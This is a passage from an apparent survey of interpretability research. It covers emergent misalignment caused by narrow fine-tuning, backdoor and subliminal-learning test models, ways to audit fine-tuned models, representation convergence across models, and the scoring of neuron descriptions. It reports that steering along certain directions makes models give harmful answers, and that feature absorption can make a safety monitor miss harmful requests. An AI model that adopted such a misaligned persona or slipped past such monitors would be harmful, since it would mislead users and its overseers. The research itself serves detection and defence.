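Vetter and colleagues instead tested whether fine-tuning on the documents could cause misalignment. In one version, they kept the human-written text as the answer, removed web formatting, and had a model generate a matching question. In another, GPT-4o-mini used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The table compares these versions with the original bad medical advice, all at the same learning rate.

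| Training examples for Gemma 3 27B | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5,400 examples of bad medical advice | 35.0% | 5.4% |
| 1,000 human-written documents with generated questions | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| 1,000 synthetic pairs based on such documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 synthetic pairs based on random documents | 4.0% | Similar to the row above |

The datasets in the last two rows both consist of synthetic questions and answers, so the higher rate with villain-related documents must come mostly from their content. The second and third rows share their content, but the human-written version mainly made the model incoherent. At a tenth of the learning rate, training on either version produced misaligned answers only about 2% of the time, so the synthetic pairs produced more misaligned answers only at the higher learning rate.

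Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of teaching a new one. A villain's monologue describes a bad character, while a harmful reply to a user shows the assistant behaving like one. The experiment does not show whether the synthetic pairs worked because they were structured like assistant replies or because a model had phrased them. Fine-tuning on replies with the same content, written by people in an assistant's style, would distinguish these explanations.

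### Recruitment, collapse or spillover

Researchers have proposed at least three accounts of what happens to the representations during harmful fine-tuning.

| Account | What fine-tuning does | What one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Strengthens an existing representation of a bad character | Blocking that representation during training prevents broad misalignment |
| Collapse | Makes the representations of different characters less distinct | The model portrays all characters less consistently |
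| Spillover | Strengthens harmful features that overlap with those in the training data | Data closer to harmful features cause more misalignment |

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for recruitment, because Nadaf looked for the representation before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf had Qwen2.5 14B read the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. The answers were identical, so differences in the activations reflected the description of the speaker. For each of four fields, Nadaf summarized these differences as a subspace consisting of four directions and all their combinations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces for different fields overlapped by 0.51 on average, while random subspaces would overlap by about 0.0008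 (4/5,120).

Removing the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

In this model, broad misalignment did not develop without the subspace. But removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow bad advice the model was supposed to learn, so the intervention may have stopped the model from representing any bad character. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning, as the model wrote its answers, reduced misalignment by just 36%. Nadaf also took the subspace from an instruction-tuned model, so the subspace may have formed in post-training rather than pre-training.

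The evidence for collapse is mostly behavioral. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had four large models answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide. Each character rated 30 items from 0 to 5, ten times each. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Consistency, measured as the inverse of the standard deviation across repeated answers, fell on average by 60% after secure code and 75% after insecure code. For a single model, these falls would mean that the standard deviation had grown to 2.5 and 4 times its original size.

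They then examined how Qwen3 235B represented 1,000 characters, using a relative of effective rank. With *p*ᵢ again the share of the variance along component *i*, it is

participation ratio = 1 / Σ *p*ᵢ².

Shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give a participation ratio of about 1.9 and an effective rank of 2.6. Moving every character by the same amount toward a villain would not change the participation ratio. In the last layer, the ratio fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about seven percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only about half a percentage point.

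Much of the inconsistency therefore comes from fine-tuning in general. The evidence for a difference in the representations comes from only one training run of each kind in one model. After training on insecure code, the average answers of different characters also moved further apart, which fits the idea of collapse less well. If one character's answer changes from 2 to 0 and another's from 3 to 5, the model expresses both more crudely but still distinguishes them. Costa and Vicente acknowledge that collapse and a shift toward a bad character can happen together.

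Minegishi and colleagues (2026) propose the spillover account in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. As Vetter and colleagues summarize it, fine-tuning data are more likely to cause emergent misalignment if their features lie close to toxic ones. The mechanism is the same overlap that Li, Chen and colleagues measured as entanglement. Costa and Vicente cite related evidence from Mingxuan Li and colleagues, who found that a prompt's distance from the center of the training data predicted harmful responses. Prompting a model to play an evil character produced a different pattern, which would be hard to explain if fine-tuning simply switched the model to an evil persona.

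Nadaf's intervention cannot distinguish recruitment from spillover, because in both accounts the harm passes through features the model already has. The accounts differ on why narrow data affect those features. Under recruitment, the model treats bad answers as evidence about their author's character, and the security course gives the author a harmless reason to write insecure code. But the framing also changes the activations, so it may change which features overlap with the training data. Nadaf's fine-tuned models also did not reproduce the contrast in behavior. They gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on code framed as educational. A clearer test would compare training sets that imply the same kind of author but differ in how much their features overlap with harmful ones.

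### Traces on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning also changes how a model represents text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through a model before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in middle-layer activations across the samples at each of the first five tokens.

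They interpreted these average differences by inserting them into a prompt that makes the model output a related word, and by using them to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model fine-tuned on false claims about baking, the first method produced words such as "culinary", and steering made the model write about cakes in response to an unrelated request for a joke.

To measure how informative the results were, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. A second agent received only ordinary answers from the models. Both could ask a limited number of further questions, and another model graded their conclusions. The 33 test models covered false facts, emergent misalignment, subliminal learning and secret words.

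| Information given to the agent | Further questions | Identified the general purpose | Identified most details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they took three models with false beliefs and replaced the part of their activations along the difference direction with the original model's. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, which would be expected if the constant signal had been interfering. The third became slightly worse at it, but replacing its activations along unrelated directions had a similar effect.

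Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, even at one ordinary example for every ten narrow ones. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. Models trained on the mixed data sometimes learned the intended false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind.

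The researchers therefore warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as realistic substitutes for chat models. A method may find the cause in a narrow model because the signal is artificially strong, then fail on models with ordinary post-training. They still consider narrow models useful for evaluating comparison methods, but recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while making sure the model learns the intended behavior.

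### A crosscoder for small changes

These traces are easy to find by subtraction, but ordinary crosscoders often miss them. A crosscoder reduces its reconstruction error most by using its latents for features that both models use constantly, so a small or rare change may not get a latent of its own.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a penalty for failing to reconstruct the difference between the models. If *x*^A and *x*^B are the activations before and after fine-tuning, the penalty is

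‖(*x*^B − *x*^A) − (W_dec^B − W_dec^A) *f*‖².

In this term, *f* includes only the 80% of latents that they set aside for differences. The other 20% represent shared features and cannot contribute to the term. They also had both models answer the same general pool of prompts and added the answers to the training text, which made differences in behavior more common in that text.

Researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten fine-tuned models. They counted a success when both steering with a latent and the text that activated it most strongly linked it to the trained behavior. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and the best earlier crosscoder on six. Delta-Crosscoder was about as informative as the direct activation differences for three of the four kinds of test model, but less informative for subliminal learning.

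The method was also applied to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B to check whether it finds differences that don't exist. The relative norms of the latents stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means a latent is equally strong in both models. This is an easy test because there was no difference to reconstruct. Comparing a model with a copy fine-tuned on harmless data would be a harder one.

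Steering with some of the latents also changed the original models' behavior. The baking latent made the original model agree with the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, and the latent for emergent misalignment produced harmful answers. Kassem and colleagues interpret the harmful behavior as an existing but normally inactive capability. Steering alone is weak evidence for this because the added direction may supply information that the original model lacked. In the baking example, the original model rejected the false claim until they added a direction learned partly from the fine-tuned model. Nadaf's evidence is stronger on this point because the subspace came from the model before harmful fine-tuning.

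### Comparing single neurons

Fine-tuning usually keeps a network's layout, so each neuron has a counterpart in the original model and researchers can compare the two without training a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap did this for models with emergent misalignment, subliminal learning and backdoors (behaviors that a specific trigger sets off). They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pre-training. They also used the neurons to build auditing methods that find the trained behavior from the weights.

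This extends the evidence for reuse to units of the network itself, beyond latents and subspaces, which depend on how researchers constructed them. But all these test models come from brief, narrow training, which puts little pressure on a model to form new representations if existing ones already lower the loss. Months of post-training on many tasks might create more new representations.

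## Whether separately trained models arrive at the same representations

Two models trained from different random weights have no built-in correspondence between their neurons, as a model and its fine-tuned copy do, so any similarity must come from their data, tasks or design. If the structure of the world largely determines what a model learns, a concept that researchers find in one model would probably exist in others, and they would not have to start again with each new model. The models' concepts might also resemble human ones, because people learn about the same world, and this would help people interpret them.

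These inferences need separate evidence. Two models can share a representation that no person would recognize, and a model can resemble people simply because people wrote its training text.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. The paper compares images and text to shadows of the same world.

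Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. They then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the images' captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations resembled those of the vision models. They also cite experiments in model stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned map, often producing a network that still works.

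"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation. Training also favors simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. The two skull-drawing networks show that a single task can be done with different representations, and on this argument a network that has to do more tasks has fewer to choose from.

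Huh and colleagues also describe a possible endpoint, in which the dot product of the vectors for two observations *a* and *b* equals

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + constant.

The fraction measures how many times more often *a* and *b* occur together than chance predicts. Karkada and colleagues used the same kind of statistic to explain the circle of months. If every event had exactly one image and one caption, these probabilities would be the same for images and text, and both kinds of model would reach the same dot products. As a test, Huh and colleagues calculated layouts of colors from co-occurrence in images and compared them with layouts from language models. Both resembled the way people perceive colors. But the assumption of exact pairs often fails, because a picture can't convey a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech" and captions omit some of what photographs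 show.

### Two similarity scores

Activation vectors from two models may have different lengths and orientations, so researchers compare how each model arranges the same inputs. Huh and colleagues mainly used mutual nearest-neighbor overlap. If *N*ᴬ(*i*) and *N*ᴮ(*i*) are the *k* inputs closest to input *i* in models A and B, then for *n* inputs

overlap = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)| / *k*.

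The other common score is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let *X* and *Y* contain the two models' activation vectors, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Both scores range from 0 to 1, and rotating either model's activations doesn't change them.

Suppose two models represent each of five words with a single number.

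| Word | Model A | Nearest in A | Model B | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| owl | 0 | duck | 0 | duck |
| duck | 1 | owl | 2 | owl |
| trout | 3 | duck | 11 | oak |
| rose | 7 | oak | 5 | oak |
| oak | 10 | rose | 6 | rose |

With *k* = 1, four of the five words have the same nearest neighbor in both models, so the overlap is 0.8. CKA is only 0.17 because, with one number per word, it equals the squared correlation between the columns, which depends heavily on the position of "trout" in model B. The two scores can support opposite conclusions about the same pair of models. Both may also mostly reflect easy features, as similarity scores did in the small networks of Lampinen and colleagues.

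Unrelated models would have an average overlap of *k*/(*n* − 1), which is 0.25 for these five words and about 0.01 for 10 neighbors among 1,024 inputs. The overlap between the language and vision models was at most 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that score indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences.

### Correcting for chance

Larger models can score higher on similarity measures without having more similar representations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons. For a fixed number of inputs, the CKA of two unrelated representations rises as their activation vectors get longer. Researchers also usually report the highest score among all pairs of layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so a high score by chance is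 more likely.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then calculated the highest score among all layer pairs again. They repeated this many times and took the level that only 5% of the scores exceeded as a threshold τ. For a real score *s*,

calibrated score = max(0, (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)).

With a threshold of 0.25, a score of 0.4 becomes 0.2, and anything below 0.25 becomes 0.

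Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ranking by capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the trend also largely disappeared for other measures of overall geometry. For neighbor overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85, although the exact distances between nearby inputs did not match. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall geometry.

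Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether this agreement holds among closely related inputs. In a set of only 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbors may be only loosely related to it because the set contains nothing closer. In a much larger collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model might match the photograph's caption with a caption about the same make of car.

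When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 to 15 million inputs, the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbors and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. The overlap between vision and language was stable only when the number of neighbors grew with the collection, to 1% of all inputs. The researchers conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved the match, but only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions does not explain the whole gap.

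They also repeated the original comparison with newer language models. Models that scored higher on tests of reasoning and general knowledge no longer matched the vision model more closely, but the trend partly held for two tests closer to ordinary text prediction.

### Untrained networks are more alike

Calibrating a similarity score against shuffled inputs corrects for similarity due to chance, but not for similarity due to architecture. Two untrained transformers may both give similar vectors to prompts that share many words. Shuffling removes this agreement from the baseline, so the calibrated score would still include it as real similarity.

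In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. For the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, they also compared versions with random weights.

| Average similarity between models | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
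| Neighbor overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Neighbor overlap shows the same difference, and its chance level here is only about 0.01, so inflated CKA cannot explain this result. Sharing an architecture is therefore enough to make two networks very similar, and a high score between two trained transformers is weak evidence that they learned the same things. Usama and Chang conclude that models start out similar and become less so with training, whereas the Platonic hypothesis implies that training makes them more similar.

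The scores are not enough to establish that conclusion. Untrained networks may be similar because they all pass on the same information about which words are present. Training could replace some of this information with learned features, and overall similarity could fall even if the models share many of those features. The comparison with untrained networks is also less informative about similarity between image and text models. An untrained vision model and an untrained language model receive different kinds of input, so there is little reason to expect architecture alone to make them group the same items together.

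Usama and Chang also found that the models' representations were more similar on problems that most models got wrong (CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Mathematics showed the reverse pattern.

Where in the network the similarity lies matters most for interpretability. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether its answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, which suggests that findings about how models process their input will transfer between models better than findings about how they reach an answer. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. In stitching experiments on image classifiers, early layers were easier to exchange than later ones, which supports the general pattern.

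Even information that transfers between models may have little effect on their answers. Probes trained to predict whether one model answered correctly were 66% accurate on other models, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate. Removing the directions these probes used changed 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, depending on the problems tested.

### Attributes, relations and distances

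Three studies from 2026 try to identify what separately trained models have in common.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that different models assign the same attributes to the same objects. In their account, an object's vector is a weighted sum of directions for its attributes, plus noise. An owl is a bird and a predator in every model, but each model has its own directions and weights. Owls and eagles can therefore be neighbors in two models even if the distance between them differs. To test this account, they trained sparse autoencoders on 30 representations from text, image and combined models. The models' neighbors usually overlapped more when computed from the autoencoders' latents than from the original activations, especially between images and text. More frequent words also had more similar neighbors across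 models, as expected if representations of rare words contain more noise. The largest models tested had 4 billion parameters. Since autoencoders also find describable latents in untrained networks, repeating the comparison on such networks would show how much of the shared structure comes from training.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues' comparison of neighbor overlap with CKA changed two things at once. Neighbor overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. In the example with five words, model A's tree runs owl–duck–trout–rose–oak and model B's runs owl–duck–rose–oak–trout. They share two of four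 links, for a score of 0.5. In the real models, this score generally rose with model size, much like neighbor overlap, and the trend remained after calibration.

They then gave each shared neighbor or link less weight if its length differed between the models:

weight = exp(−|ln(*d*ᴬ/*d*ᴮ)| / τ).

Here *d*ᴬ and *d*ᴮ are the lengths in the two models, each rescaled by that model's typical distance, and τ sets the tolerance. At τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to about 0.39. With this tolerance, neighbor overlap kept 39% of its original value and tree overlap kept 35%. Stricter tolerances reduced both further and flattened the trend with model size. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

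Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the earlier studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strictness. If two models have the same distance between every pair of inputs, they must also rank those distances in the same order, and therefore have the same neighbors and the same spanning tree. The reverse does not hold, and matching neighbors do not guarantee matching trees. Shi and colleagues arrange such criteria in a lattice, which orders them by strictness but allows pairs in which neither is stricter. Huh and colleagues claim a kind of convergence near the strict end of the lattice, but their main evidence, neighbor overlap, is near the weak end.

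Their experiments also weaken several of the other conclusions. About 88% of the links shared by two models' spanning trees connected an input to its nearest neighbor, as both shared links do in the example, so tree overlap adds little evidence of global agreement beyond what neighbor overlap provides. Neighbor overlap falls in larger collections at least partly because ten neighbors cover a smaller region as the collection grows, which means agreement is being measured at a smaller scale.

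The calibration by Gröger and colleagues can itself remove a trend, because the threshold for the best pair of layers may grow faster than the score. Across three sizes of LLaMA, the rank correlation between model size and CKA changed from 0.68 to −0.85 after calibration. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, with the activations prepared as in the original study, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of four model families. They therefore consider global convergence an open question. However, omitting the preparation step that limits extreme activations reversed the trend in a middle layer of the BLOOMZ models for both CKA and neighbor overlap.

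The three accounts agree that models match better on which inputs belong together than on how far apart they are, but the accounts differ on the rest of the layout. Shi and colleagues found that stretching or compressing the distances without changing their ranking explained almost none of the remaining mismatch.

The training recipe can also determine whether distances match. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders on separate samples of the same kind of data. Without weight decay, which penalizes large weights, none of the 48 pairs at any finite sample size matched closely in CKA, and more data did not help. With weight decay, they matched reliably once there were at least 4,096 training examples. This fits the proof by Braun and colleagues that small weights rule out most alternative arrangements. Two networks can therefore have matching distances because of a training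 rule their developers chose, and not only because of structure in the world.

### What a shared representation is about

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) object that similarity between models does not determine what their representations are about. They draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state becomes active for dogs and, in poor light, for some horses. It may represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it may represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and never be mistaken. Finding a state in a second model that is active in exactly the same cases would not settle which of these either state represents.

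Landau and Keren look for an answer in theories that tie the meaning of a state to its function. Ruth Millikan based function on evolutionary history, which neural networks don't have. Nicholas Shea also allows functions to arise through learning, if a state reliably helps a system succeed. How later parts of the system use the state also matters. On this view, a state in an image classifier represents dogs if training kept it because it helped later layers identify dogs. If the state responds to a horse, that response is an error and would have increased the loss during training.

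It is less clear what a language model's internal state tracks, because the pre-training loss only scores predictions of text. This might mean that the state tracks what people write about dogs rather than dogs themselves. Landau and Keren recommend mechanistic analysis to find out which parts of a model use a state and for what. They also point out that the evidence is compatible with a weaker claim than convergence on reality, namely that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

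Some recent experiments compare how models use their representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) found, for each word (or each class label, in image classifiers), the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to output it. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately converted one model's directions into another's, including those for words left out of the fitting. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) applied stitching to models that predict how an environment will change, and several of the combined models could still plan well.

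These results are better evidence than neighbor overlap that a concept found in one model will transfer to another, because they test what the representations do. They are weaker evidence that the concepts resemble ours, because the rotation was fitted and tested on words and class labels that people chose. It could succeed even if the models also shared many concepts for which people have no word. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that reason and perform like people, which could make models more humanlike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

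## How much of a model short written descriptions can explain

A large language model has too many neurons for people to describe one by one, so researchers have other language models write the descriptions. They score each description by how well it predicts the activity of the neuron or latent on new text. These scores are the main evidence on how much of a trained model people can describe in words.

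### Three ways to score a description

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) summarizes the usual method, which Bills and colleagues first proposed for neurons in 2023. Researchers run a lot of text through the model and collect passages that strongly activate one neuron or latent. A language model reads these passages and writes a short description of what they have in common. Another model then uses the description to make predictions about new text.

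Suppose a neuron is active whenever a passage mentions watermelon, and three models describe it as responding to "food", "watermelon" and "watermelon in recipes". The first description is too broad and the last is too narrow.

In detection, a judge model reads the description and predicts which passages activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron activates on ten passages that mention watermelon but not on ten random passages, one of which mentions another food. With the description "food", the judge is right about all ten watermelon passages and nine of the random ones, so its accuracy is 95%. Now suppose the random passages are replaced with ten about other fruit, which don't activate the neuron either. The judge wrongly predicts that all ten will, and its accuracy falls to 50%.

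In a second test, a model writes new passages from the description alone, and researchers check whether these activate the neuron. The narrow description passes easily, but the broad one fails because most passages about food will not mention watermelon.

| Description | Detection against random text | Detection against other fruit | Written passages that activate the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| "food" | 95% | 50% | Few |
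| "watermelon" | 100% | 100% | All |
| "watermelon in recipes" | 70% | 70% | All |

Simulation is more demanding, because a model has to predict the neuron's activation at every token. For "ripe watermelon and melon sorbet", it might predict 0, 10, 0, 5 and 0 when the real activations are 0, 8, 2, 0 and 0, a correlation of 0.81. Researchers can also replace the real activations in the network with the predicted ones and measure how well the network still works.

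### Latents that miss part of their own concept

When a description of a neuron fails these tests, the description is at fault, because the neuron is part of the network. When a latent's description fails, the description may still be right, because the latent is part of a learned approximation and may not respond to some of the texts it should. Tian and colleagues separated the two problems by leaving out the description. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a latent and had it write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. For example, a watermelon latent that is active on seven of the ten new passages has a sensitivity of 0.7.

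The study tested latents from a dictionary of about a million, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 latents whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check whether the new passages differed too much from a latent's original examples, people compared some of them with those examples, without knowing which passages had activated the latent. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it.

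The share of insensitive latents may be higher in the full dictionary, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude about four fifths of the latents they sampled. The excluded latents were active too rarely or were inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. One known cause is absorption, in which, for example, a latent for mathematics stays inactive on text about algebra because a more specific algebra latent is active instead. A monitor that relied on a latent for harmful requests could therefore miss some of them, even if every passage that activated the latent was harmful.

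### Why researchers turned away from neurons

Neurons scored poorly in early tests of interpretability, including two from 2023 that Cammarata recalls. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

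Superposition could explain why neurons are hard to describe briefly. If features overlap, the combination that activates a given neuron is close to arbitrary, and no short description will fit it. Researchers would first have to separate the features. Sparse autoencoders looked promising for this because their dictionaries can have many more latents than a layer has neurons, and the passages that activate a latent often have an obvious theme. But a sparse autoencoder is a second network with errors of its own, and Leask and colleagues found that there is no single correct dictionary.

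### Neurons reconsidered

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. Those comparisons used the MLP layer's output to the residual stream, a vector whose coordinates have no special meaning. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' own activations.

They looked for the smallest set of neurons with which Llama 3.1 8B could still make verbs agree with their subjects. For a set *C*, they replaced the activations of all other neurons with their averages and measured *m*, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. Then

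faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)),

where *M* is the intact model and ∅ is the model with every neuron averaged. If *m* is 5 for the intact model, 1 with every neuron averaged and 4.8 with only the chosen neurons intact, faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. Using activations instead of outputs made the necessary set about 100 times smaller. With a better method of choosing neurons, about 200 were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, which made neurons about as economical as the latents of an autoencoder.

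These sentences follow a few simple templates, and people may be unable to describe what a set of neurons does even if the set is small. Another experiment came closer to showing that small sets can be described. It used questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented individual steps, such as finding the state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

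Cammarata made a much broader claim in October 2026. In current models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive, and Cammarata counts these two poles separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3 32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to the way neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. Under this explanation, each new meaning is close to an earlier one, whereas superposition would let a neuron combine any features that seldom interfere with each other. Recursive generalization would also mean that smaller networks have neurons for broader categories, such as one for all cars, where larger networks have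 several for different kinds of car.

InceptionV1, an image classifier, supplied the early examples of polysemantic neurons, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that became common after InceptionV1 because they help deep layers learn. In the retrained model, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. If other researchers confirm this, the field drew a general conclusion from neurons that were unreadable because of one model's design. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata also now thinks that the famous neuron for cats and cars simply responds to a V shape found in both.

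The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, where Cammarata works, has more systematic tests. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. To count a neuron's functions, they traced which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output, then grouped its activations by these connections. Most neurons had either a single group or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron for Colorado had a second, rare group for "tornado".

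AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions. Tigges and colleagues scored the descriptions in all three ways, and also removed the weakest activations to see how much the model depended on them.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Detecting passages that activate the neuron | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Replacing an ablated neuron with simulated activations | 73% of the restorable damage repaired |
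| Writing text that activates the neuron | Stronger activations than any in a 10-billion-token corpus |
| Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations | Loss 2.9% higher |

The simulation score covers only strong activations, and it is a percentage of the largest possible recovery in loss. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that increase could be reversed, a score of 73% would mean that the simulated activations reversed about 0.006.

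### Reading what a neuron adds

A neuron can be active in unrelated contexts and still do the same thing in each. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron did not mention the name.

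To read what neurons add, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Multiplying the final activation vector by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token, but later layers still have to transform a vector from the middle of the model. The lens stands in for those layers with a single matrix,

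*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*).

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the residual stream at layer *l* and token *t*, and *t*′ is the same token or a later one. The derivative is a table of how much each number in the final vector changes when each number in the earlier one increases slightly. Averaging over tokens and 1,000 prompts gives *J*ₗ. The reading is then

softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*J*ₗ*h*)),

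where *W*ᵤ is the unembedding matrix, norm rescales the vector as the model itself does, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Averaging a vector's effects across contexts picks out the words it makes more likely in general. Suppose adding a vector raises the score for "John" by 2 in one context and by 1 in another. It also raises the score for "bread" by 3 in the first context but lowers it by 3 in the second. The average effects are 1.5 for "John" and 0 for "bread", so the lens lists "John" and leaves out "bread".

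The lens can find words that are not in the text. When the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens found "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. Post-training also made reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appear in the lens while the model was still reading the user's message, which suggests that the model had begun to process the message from the assistant's point of view.

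The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Most of a model's features lie outside the part of activation space that the lens describes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace some of the noise to a minority of token positions that distort the average. They group similar activations, calculate a matrix for each group, and combine the matrices using learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. The improved lens revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably.

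A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so the lens can translate that vector into words. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. The vectors kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This answers the older objection that each layer might need its own dictionary.

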